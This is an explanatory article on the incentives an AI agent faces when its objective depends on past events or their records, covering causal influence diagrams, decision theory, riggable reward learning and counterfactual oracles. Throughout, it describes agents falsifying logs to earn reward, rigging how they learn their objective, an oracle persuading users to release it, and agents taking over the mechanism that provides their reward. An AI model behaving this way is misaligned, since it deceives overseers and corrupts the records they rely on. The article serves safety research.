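# Incentives created when an AI's objective depends on past events or records

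## Past events, their records and what an agent can affect

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The objective is a quantity, such as a reward, a score or a utility function, that training or planning selects the agent's choices to maximise. Textbook objectives mostly concern the future, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel, but many practical ones depend on past events. For example, an assistant tries to carry out an instruction that its user typed an hour ago, and a robot earns points if someone has pressed an approval button. Some proposals for safe AI would have the agent serve the wishes that a person held before the agent spoke to them.

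A past event here is one that has already happened when the agent chooses, so nothing the agent does can cause or prevent it. Designers find this attractive because the agent cannot manipulate such an event, and one family of reward-learning designs, known as uninfluenceable, builds on this idea. But neither the agent nor its designers can observe the past directly. They rely on records, such as logs, sensor readings, memories and documents, which carry information about past events. Because these records exist in the present, the agent may well be able to change them.

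### A bonus for last year's inspections

Suppose a factory must carry out fifty-two weekly safety inspections a year, and each January the owner pays the site manager $100 for every inspection in last year's log. Last year the staff carried out forty. An accurate log earns the manager $4,000, but the manager could earn another $1,200 by adding twelve false entries on 3 January.

The manager's bonus depends on the number of entries in the log, though the owner may describe it as a bonus for inspections. "Fifty-two inspections took place" and "the log has fifty-two entries" are different targets. When people keep the log carefully, the two numbers match every year, and the payments alone don't show which one the owner is rewarding. The numbers differ once someone forgets to enter an inspection or enters one that never happened. By January, when the year's inspections are over, only the number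 of entries can still change. The same is true if an AI agent replaces the manager and receives the bonus as its reward.

In April 2013 a federal judge in Tennessee sentenced a former safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor at Tennessee Valley Authority nuclear sites, to 78 months in prison. The manager had hidden injuries to obtain more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses, according to *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2013). When the manager was convicted, the same office reported that the jury had heard evidence of over 80 injuries that the manager had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2012). The company had already paid back twice the value of the bonuses. The manager could not undo an injury once it had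 happened, but could still affect how it was recorded.

Record tampering means changing a record, or the device that makes it, so that it shows a better past than the real one. AI researchers use a closely related term, measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines it as an AI system's manipulation of multiple measurements to create the illusion of good results in place of the desired outcome. Having multiple measurements matters in practice because an owner who distrusts the log might add door-badge data and a camera, and an agent would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

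The most obvious incentive that a backward-looking objective can create is to falsify the record. Two others can arise even if the agent can't alter the log and the objective somehow depends on the inspections themselves.

One incentive is to manage the evidence, or manage the news, which means choosing an act because it is a sign of something good, even though the act doesn't cause it. Suppose the AI agent also ran the factory last year but starts January with no memory of it. Agents configured to be thorough tend to complete their inspections and to hold a voluntary fire drill in January. Holding the drill would therefore be evidence that the agent completed its inspections last year. It would not add to last year's total, but an agent that values good news about the past has some reason to hold it.

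The other incentive is to influence the past acausally, through a dependence that involves no chain of cause and effect. Suppose instead that last year's owner ran a detailed simulation of the agent, and funded the inspections only if the simulated agent reported honestly the following January. The owner has already decided, but the decision depended on the result of a copy of the agent's reasoning, and the agent is now running that same reasoning. Some philosophers hold that the agent can therefore treat its choice as influencing the funding. An agent that manages the news doesn't need to assume this, because a correlation is enough for its purposes.

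### The path test

Whether an agent has any reason to interfere with something is a causal question, and a causal influence diagram can answer part of it. The diagram is a graph of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. It has three kinds of node: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, which the agent maximises; and chance events, which cover everything else. An arrow into a chance event or a utility represents causal influence, while an arrow into a decision means only that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it makes that decision.

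*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the notation with a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, where the utility is the person's fitness. The best recommendation depends on how active the person has been. The program cannot measure this directly, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from activity to the step count and to fitness, from the step count to the decision, and from the decision to fitness. The step count is a record of past activity, and the program uses it only as information. No arrow leads directly from the step count to fitness, so a false count would not help the program.

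Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, split the question of control into whether the agent can affect something and whether doing so would change the agent's utility. Their example is a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and who cares about the students' test results. Attendance meets both conditions. Student illness meets only the second, because it affects attendance but the lecturer's decision does not affect it. The reviews the lecturer has just received for a recent paper meet neither, because they are already written and are irrelevant to the test.

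The exact criterion comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Take an optimal policy and the utility U it yields. Now imagine that one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under some different decision, while everything else responds to the decision that the agent actually makes. Call the resulting utility U′. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the expected values of U and U′ differ. The theorem is that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path of this form:

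decision → … → X → … → utility

If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to the utility, then changing X does not change the utility. In both cases, U′ equals U. To complete the proof, the paper constructs, for any diagram with a path from the decision through X to the utility, a set of numerical relationships under which the incentive appears.

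In the factory, the log passes the test because it lies on a path from the agent's January decision to the bonus (decision → log → bonus), so falsifying it can be a means to reward. Last year's inspections also have a path to the bonus through the log, but they fail the test because no arrow runs to them from the January decision. The agent would still be better off if there had been more of them. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has "value of control", meaning that a decision-maker would gain from setting it if it could, and they distinguish this from an incentive that the agent can act on.

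A hopeful designer has a different diagram in mind, with an arrow to the bonus directly from the inspections and none from the log. In that diagram the log also fails the test, and the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. It is difficult, however, to build a system that matches the diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of diagram to argue that, in training generally, developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on something they do not observe. In its example of a program that answers questions about the weather, the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective. Similarly, an owner who did not watch the inspections has to base the bonus on a log, a badge reader or somebody's word.

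Neither factory diagram has an arrow from January back to the previous year. This is a mild assumption about physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001, revised October 2025) notes that no empirical phenomena seem to require an effect to come before its cause. Some philosophers and physicists do invoke backward causation to explain correlations between entangled quantum particles, but others explain the same experiments without it. Even its defenders mostly claim that a later cause would have helped make the past what it was, not that anyone could change it. None of the candidate processes would let a site manager affect last year's inspections, so physical backward causation can be set aside.

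The test can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that it is present. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. One node can depend causally on another only if a path leads to it from that node, but a path doesn't guarantee dependence. For example, if the factory's accountant discards every entry dated after 31 December, adding later entries earns the agent nothing, even though the diagram still contains the path. The test also doesn't measure the strength of an incentive or cover side effects. An agent with no reason to alter the log might still corrupt it while tidying a database.

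A finding that the agent has no incentive to alter the log is reliable only if the diagram's arrows are correct. A designer who believes the log is read-only will leave out the arrow from the decision to the log, so the test will find no such incentive. If the agent actually has an administrator's password that lets it edit the log, that finding is wrong.

How an agent treats a record also depends on how the record affects its reward. Everitt and colleagues show that if a record affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the record is to make it more informative. For example, an agent that uses a log to decide which machines to check next, and earns nothing for the entries themselves, has reason to keep the log accurate. A bonus for the entries adds a second path from the log to the reward, which gives the agent a reason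 to introduce errors in its favour. The paper treats influence through this second path as tampering with the inputs of a reward function.

*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to an actual training method, which trains an agent to look only one step ahead and adds an overseer's approval to each step's reward. An agent trained this way can have a control incentive only on the state and rewards that its current action produces. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, can have one on every state and reward from the current step onward. Neither agent can have a control incentive on states or rewards from before the current step.

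### When an act is evidence about the past

The path test covers what a decision causes, but not whether the decision is also evidence about past events. The fire drill doesn't cause past inspections, but it is correlated with them. Two standard theories of rational choice give opposite answers on whether an agent should count such a correlation in favour of an act.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both in one notation. Let A be an act. Let K stand for the upstream factors, meaning everything that the act does not causally affect, and C for the downstream factors, which it does affect. Pr is the agent's probability and u its utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by

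EDT: Σ_K Pr(K | A) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

and causal decision theory (CDT) by

CDT: Σ_K Pr(K) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

The second sum, which averages over the effects of the act given a fixed background, is the same in both lines. The rules differ only in how they weight each possible background. EDT uses Pr(K | A), the background's probability given that the agent performs the act, while CDT uses Pr(K), which is the same for every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the division into factors within and beyond the agent's influence to the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

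*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes the contrast between EDT and CDT precise in statistical terms. EDT compares the average outcome among agents who in fact perform an act with the average among those who do not. CDT compares the average outcome if an outside intervention made everybody perform the act with the average if it made everybody refrain.

The agent can't affect last year's inspections (part of K), but it can affect the January log (part of C). If falsifying an entry is no evidence about last year's inspections, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) value it identically, and an agent rewarded for each entry has the same reason to cheat under either. The two theories disagree about whether to hold the drill. Suppose the objective is worth $5,000 if all of last year's inspections took place, the drill costs $200, and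 the probability that all the inspections took place is 0.8 given a drill and 0.6 given none. Under EDT, holding the drill is worth 0.8 × $5,000 − $200 = $3,800 and skipping it is worth 0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000, so the agent holds it. Under CDT, the probability is a fixed number p either way, because the drill can't affect past inspections. Holding the drill is worth $5,000p − $200 and skipping it is worth $5,000p, so the agent skips it.

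The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The payoffs are these:

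| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The forecast is a past event and belongs to K. Assume the forecast is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT favours taking one. Under CDT, let p be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so CDT favours taking both by $1,000, whatever p is.

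One-boxers point out that they tend to end up rich, while two-boxers point out that the money was either in the box or missing before anyone chose. It is still disputed whether EDT is flawed for favoring actions that would be good news about things the agent can't affect, and Sjölander finds no consensus after decades of argument over Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

Functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent theory, accepts the one-boxers' verdict but rejects their reason for it. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and selects the output that would have the best results given that everything running or accurately modelling the same function will also produce it. Isaacs and Levinstein describe FDT as keeping the CDT formula but changing K to include only what does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

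Newcomb's predictor modelled that procedure, so the forecast falls outside K and an FDT agent takes one box. In the factory, the owner plays the same role by simulating the agent before funding the inspections, so FDT treats the funding as dependent on how the agent decides to report in January. The thorough configuration leads to both the inspections and the fire drill, but nothing last year computed or predicted the agent's decision about the drill. FDT therefore does not treat last year's events as dependent on that decision, and an FDT agent keeps its $200.

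## The view that a settled past is a safe basis for an objective

The clearest case for tying an objective to the past is a thought experiment in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An envelope contains a slip of paper with a reward function written on it, which is a rule that gives a number to every course of events the agent might go through. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) compare three instructions to the agent: maximise the reward that somebody wrote there an hour ago, maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain an hour from now, or maximise the reward it would have contained an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on.

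An agent that must maximise next hour's reward can write the slip itself and choose a reward that is easy to earn. If the agent must instead maximise the reward written an hour ago, burning or swapping the slip would not change what was written, and the agent would lose its best evidence about its task. The instruction about a world without the agent refers to the future but is just as hard to exploit. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what would have been written in the agent's absence.

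If an objective depends only on something the agent cannot affect, the agent gains nothing by trying to manipulate it and only has to find out what the objective is. Armstrong and colleagues attach one condition, that the agent properly obeys the instruction, and work out what follows if it holds. The condition assumes that the objective refers to the act of writing on the slip, not to the slip as it is now. Whether designers can ensure this, or can identify a past person's wishes in a mass of data, is a separate dispute.

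### Learning an objective while acting on it

Designers can rarely write a reward function that captures everything they care about, so many systems learn one from human feedback. If the learning finishes before the agent starts to act, the agent has little chance to interfere with it. Armstrong and colleagues study the harder case, in which the agent learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. The agent's actions can then affect the person giving the feedback.

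In their formal model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The full sequence of actions and observations is the history, h. The environment, μ, determines the probability of each observation given what came before. The agent does not know which environment it is in and starts with a prior, ξ, over the possible ones. Its policy, π, determines how it acts. A learning process, ρ, is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition is deliberately loose enough to include "ask the owner and believe the answer" and also "read the slip at the end", even if the agent wrote the slip.

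A learning process is uninfluenceable if another rule, η, lies behind it, one that gives probabilities for reward functions from the environment alone:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The first factor gives the correct reward function in each environment. The second is the probability of each environment given what the agent has seen. The history matters only as evidence about the environment.

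Unriggable is a weaker condition. One can average reward functions like any other lists of numbers, so let e(h) be the average reward function that the process delivers after the complete history h:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

Suppose the agent has reached some partial history h_m. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) from there on,

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h),

is the same for every policy π, and if this holds for every h_m. Otherwise it is riggable.

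*Learning and manipulating learning*, an informal companion to the paper, ties this condition to the rule that a reasoner cannot expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose somebody has already tossed a coin, where heads selects one reward function and tails another. An agent that looks at the coin is equally likely to become certain of either reward function, so its average belief is even odds, the same as if it hadn't looked. If the agent can turn the coin over, the average depends on what it does, and the process is riggable.

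### Two parents and two careers

The paper's running example is a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child will end up with either the banker's reward function, R_B, or the doctor's, R_D. Reward is easier to get in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D. The child's only action is to ask either the mother or the father. That parent gives a definite answer, which determines the child's reward function.

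There are four possible environments. In BB both parents would answer "banker", in BD the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", in DB the reverse, and in DD both would answer "doctor". In what follows, the learning process stays the same and only the child's prior changes, which is enough to move the process from one category to another.

| Child's prior | Average reward function after asking the mother | After asking the father | Category |
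|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, ½ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, ¼ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

When the parents are sure to agree, a suitable η is easy to find. It makes R_B correct in BB and R_D correct in DD. Which one is correct is settled before the child asks, and either parent's answer will reveal it.

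When all four environments are equally likely, the child still cannot change the odds, since each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But no η fits. Suppose one did. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain, equally likely, and R_B is certain. P(R_B | η, BB) and P(R_B | η, BD) must therefore average 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, both must equal 1, so R_B is correct in BD. If the father says "doctor", DD and BD remain, and the same reasoning makes R_D correct in BD, which is a contradiction. So when the parents disagree, there is no fact about the right career until the child picks a parent.

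When the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking. The child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask, and a child that maximises reward will ask the mother.

### Why an uninfluenceable process cannot be rigged

The proof takes three steps. Start from the probability that the agent, at h_m and following π, expects the process to end up giving some reward function R:

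Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ)

= Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_m, ξ)

The second line substitutes the definition of uninfluenceable, and the third changes the order of the sums. The last line again uses the rule about evidence, that the agent's current belief about the environment equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. The policy π no longer appears, so every policy gives the same answer. Because this is true of each reward function, it is also true of their average, so the process is unriggable.

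The last step assumes that the agent's policy carries no evidence about the environment. Strictly, the inner sum equals P(μ | h_m, π, ξ), the probability of an environment given the history so far and the agent's policy, and π can be dropped only under that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues build the assumption into their causal graph, where the policy and the environment are separate starting points with no common cause. The probability that a policy selects the actions in a history is then the same in every environment, so it cancels when the agent updates its beliefs. The guarantee can fail for an agent that violates the assumption by treating its own choices as signs of what has already happened, like the one that holds a fire drill in January.

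### Fair odds with a reversed result

An unriggable process can still be unsafe, as a chess example in the same paper shows. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays. On heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent may press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

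Ryan Carey, a researcher on agent incentives, guessed in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020) that a process is unriggable if the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function on average, while being uninfluenceable is closer to having no effect in any individual case. The chess switch has a complete effect in every individual case, but the effects cancel out on average.

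*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an earlier version of this problem. An agent considers two values, baking cakes and causing deaths, equally likely to be the right one. It can produce three units of one or one unit of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If it makes whichever is easier, its expected utility is ½ × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source first tells it that the right value is the harder one, it will make one unit of that instead, for a utility of 1. The agent therefore has reason to avoid the source, even though the news would leave cake and death as likely as before. Armstrong proposed requiring that the agent's actions leave the expected probabilities unchanged given any fact, not just overall, but did not know how to build such an agent and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

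Unriggability and uninfluenceability are closer than they appear in the chess case. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for observations and the same average reward function after every history. Every policy therefore has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

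Provably, no η that uses only R_B and R_D fits the four equally likely environments, but one does fit if it can use new reward functions. It assigns 1½R_B − ½R_D to BB, 1½R_D − ½R_B to DD, and an even mixture of R_B and R_D to the two environments where the parents disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of their reward functions is R_B. For each of the other three possible answers, the average is likewise the reward function for the career named.

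*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more everyday example, in which a ghost already has a fixed opinion about a child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost takes over that parent and gives its own answer. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but they now reveal the opinion the ghost already held.

The post also argues that the remaining difference matters in practice. If the child finds a parent's diary, its probabilities for BD and DB will probably become unequal, and it can then influence the result by choosing whom to ask. The ghost's diary would shift the child's expectations about both parents equally. A process that stays unriggable whatever true information the agent learns is uninfluenceable, while one that is unriggable only because two probabilities happen to match will probably become riggable as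 the agent learns more.

The theorem offers only limited reassurance. The equivalent process recommends the same behaviour, so the chess agent will press the switch under the uninfluenceable description too. The mathematics will supply a "fact" for the agent to learn, but it may not be one that anyone cares about.

### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that lowers its score under every possible reward function. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now lowers the score by 1 under either reward function. Asking her is then a waste whichever career is right, since a banker would get 9 instead of 10 and a doctor 0 instead of 1. The child still asks her, because it then ends up with the banker's reward function and a score of 9, compared with 1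 if it asks the father.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if some other policy is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function that the process could produce. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent do it. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, so that any average of reward functions becomes the corresponding average of their replacements, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

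The construction behind the second theorem is short. If a process is riggable, there is a point at which one action, a, leads on average to a reward function R₁, while another action, a′, leads to a different one, R₂. Relabel them so that they pay as follows, with zero for every other course of events:

| | After a | After a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| R₂ | −1 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, a′ earns exactly 1 more than a. But R₁ applies if the agent picks a, and R₂ applies if it picks a′. The agent therefore picks a, which earns 1, over a′, which earns 0.

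The theorem is about the learning process rather than any particular pair of rewards. A riggable process may behave well for years if the reward functions it chooses between are about equally easy to satisfy, but a designer who keeps the process and changes the reward functions cannot be sure it will still behave well.

### Asking what would have happened

The instruction about a world without the agent points to a general repair, which can turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designer picks a default policy, π₀, such as doing nothing or going straight to the mother. In each environment, the correct reward function becomes whatever the original process would have delivered if the agent had followed the default:

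P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side. They can help the agent find out which environment it is in, and so what the default would have led to, but they cannot change the answer. The agent also no longer has to carry out the default, so it can skip the visit if it already knows what the mother would say.

The repair moves some of the difficulty elsewhere, because the agent must be able to estimate what would have happened if events had gone differently. The objective also depends heavily on the choice of default. "Go straight to the mother" and "go straight to the father" are both uninfluenceable, but they define different objectives whenever the parents disagree.

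Armstrong and colleagues compared repaired and unrepaired agents in a simulated four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Reaching the money adds 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor's, and every turn subtracts 0.1. Whichever parent the agent visits first determines its reward function. An agent that visits neither keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions.

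The researchers trained a standard agent, which used this process unchanged, and a counterfactual agent, whose default was to walk east to the mother. Both used Q-learning, a basic method that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect after each action in each situation. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. In the table, the nominal score is the standard agent's reward according to its own reward function, and the true score is its reward according to the mother's answer.

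| What the agent believes | Standard agent, nominal | Standard agent, true | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents get the money. The counterfactual agent steps straight north and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent spends five turns walking to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward function doesn't become R_B until it hears her say so.

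The standard agent does much worse when it knows that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asks, half of its reward function still rewards money, so it goes north without asking and scores ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own reward function. By the reward function that either parent would have named, it scores −0.1. Armstrong described the same behavior in 2015. His agent, split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, expects 1.5 if it doesn't ask and 1 if it does, so it avoids asking.

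When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time, his answer matches the mother's and the agent averages 5.2. The other half, it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother instead. If the parents are sure to agree, it also asks the father, since his answer is equally good evidence of what the mother would say.

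This experiment illustrates a theory and provides little evidence about large trained models. The agents have only 36 possible states, few enough to work out the best scores by hand. The runs also show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the perverse policies without prompting. The comparison treats the mother's answer as correct by definition, which favours the agent that consults her by default. This explains the 2.45 but not the −0.1, because in that case both parents would have given the same answer.

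### An oracle that nobody reads

The counterfactual idea has been developed furthest for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can do well by making a self-fulfilling one, and a sufficiently capable oracle might persuade its users to release it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's escape and escape would bring it the highest possible reward.

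Their counterfactual oracle works as follows. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and the oracle produces an answer, o. A random device then decides, with a small probability, to trigger an erasure. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known and scores the answer against it. The reward is therefore

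R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure, E, happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. Given an erasure, its expected value is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

where E[F | E] is the expected value of F given an erasure and Var is the variance. Since nobody reads an erased answer, o affects neither of those quantities, and the oracle does best by setting o = E[F | E]. It predicts what will happen if nobody sees the prediction. An answer that would persuade its readers to release the oracle earns nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is already zero.

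Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. A published forecast is partly self-confirming, because the company then makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. Over training, the network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if its forecasts were not published. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5 for the same company, the only figure that would match the resulting profit (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

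Knowing what would happen without the forecast is useful for some questions but not others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that it is useful for warnings, because people who ask an oracle about future risks hope that someone will act on the predictions and prevent them from coming true. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original design as two linked copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the copy where the answer goes unread has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other copy.

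This design depends on future events, since the share price is three months off and the erasure comes after the oracle has answered. The oracle is safe, to the extent that it is, because its answer cannot affect the outcome that determines its score. No answer can affect a past event, but the oracle's designers must engineer this independence for a future one, and Armstrong and O'Rourke list several ways to lose it. The reward must be episodic, meaning that it may add up the scores for several questions that share one erasure but must not depend on later episodes, or the oracle could gain from steering them. The automatic scorer must resist manipulation. It must also have something to measure, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. If users respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may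 anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Armstrong's 2015 paper contains an earlier sketch of the design. The sketch came from utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's payoffs so that it gains nothing by changing the chance of some event.

### What designers must settle in advance

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, because the agent's actions can affect what those people do. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must work out a great deal rigorously beforehand. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that hold in the physical world. Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem open and suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and revise.

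Basing an objective on the settled past poses a dilemma. An agent whose objective is to follow a slip placed in an envelope an hour ago has no reason to forge a new slip. But it also has no reason to obey if the owner returns and says the slip was a mistake, unless the slip provided for that. *Reward function learning the learning process* holds that anything involving human feedback is generally riggable, and that designers may reasonably accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits.

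Small additions can also undo the property without anyone noticing. In an example from *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot earns reward for admitting users to a private forum if they know the password. Letting it send one fixed message that asks for the password does no harm. But if it can send any message, it can tell every user the password and then admit them. What users know had seemed like a fact the bot could only discover, but now the bot can change it.

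A process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. As *Reward function learning the learning process* notes, "Learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a reward function that never changes. The theorems protect the choice of a reward function, but not whatever the chosen function measures. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. If the process assigns that function probability 1 whatever happens, the agent cannot rig the choice, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The same objection applies to the factory owner's bonus. If the owner irrevocably decided last year to pay for each entry in the log, the agent cannot alter that decision but still gains from every false entry.

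The deepest objection is that the relevant fact about the past may not exist. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, an early post that defined the idea in terms of the world's initial state, describes two positions. Optimists about learning human values think a person's true values are already fixed when the agent starts, so the agent only has to infer them. Pessimists reply that people construct their deepest values by reflecting over time, so at the start there is nothing definite to infer. Another commenter answers that the values are implicit in how the person's brain already works, because otherwise the person would not care where the reflection led.

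The exchange ends by distinguishing narrow values from detailed views about how the universe should go in the long run. Narrow values, such as whether someone is having a pleasant time or is in control of their machines, plausibly exist at the outset, but the detailed views probably do not. If that is right, a settled past is a much better basis for "carry out the instruction I typed an hour ago" than for "do what I would ultimately have wanted".

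Even narrow preferences change, and someone has to decide which version counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that current methods leave open whether a system should serve a person's past, present or future self, and that they give agents incentives to influence what people want. Tying the objective to the past self removes the agent's reason to make people's wishes easier to satisfy, but it also gives their later wishes no weight, which few people would accept from an assistant for long.

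## The view that an agent only ever optimises the record

The envelope argument works only if the agent's objective refers to what somebody wrote an hour ago, not to the slip as it is now. On a second view, an agent trained on a score never meets this condition because, whatever the designers intend, the computer that calculates the score can use only the data that exist when the calculation runs.

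The argument for this view depends on the order of events. Suppose the factory owner calculates last year's bonus at the end of January. Information about the inspections can reach that calculation only if something preserves it through the month, and during that month the agent is working and can alter whatever is within its reach.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to modern training methods. In reinforcement learning theory, the mechanism that provides reward is outside the agent's environment, so the agent can earn more only by changing the world that the mechanism observes. In a real system, the reward is a number in computer memory, and a general-purpose agent acts in the same world as that computer. The paper concludes that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward takes over the mechanism. It compares this to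 a bear cub that does tricks for fish but has no reason to do them once it is big enough to take the fish from the trainer's hand.

An agent might never come to see its task as optimising the record, but evidence alone can't prevent it from doing so. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If its designers send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. Similarly, the factory's agent can't tell from an accurate log whether the owner pays for inspections or for log entries. If the log is wrong and nobody notices, the payment matches the entries, which is evidence that the owner pays for entries.

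### The delusion box

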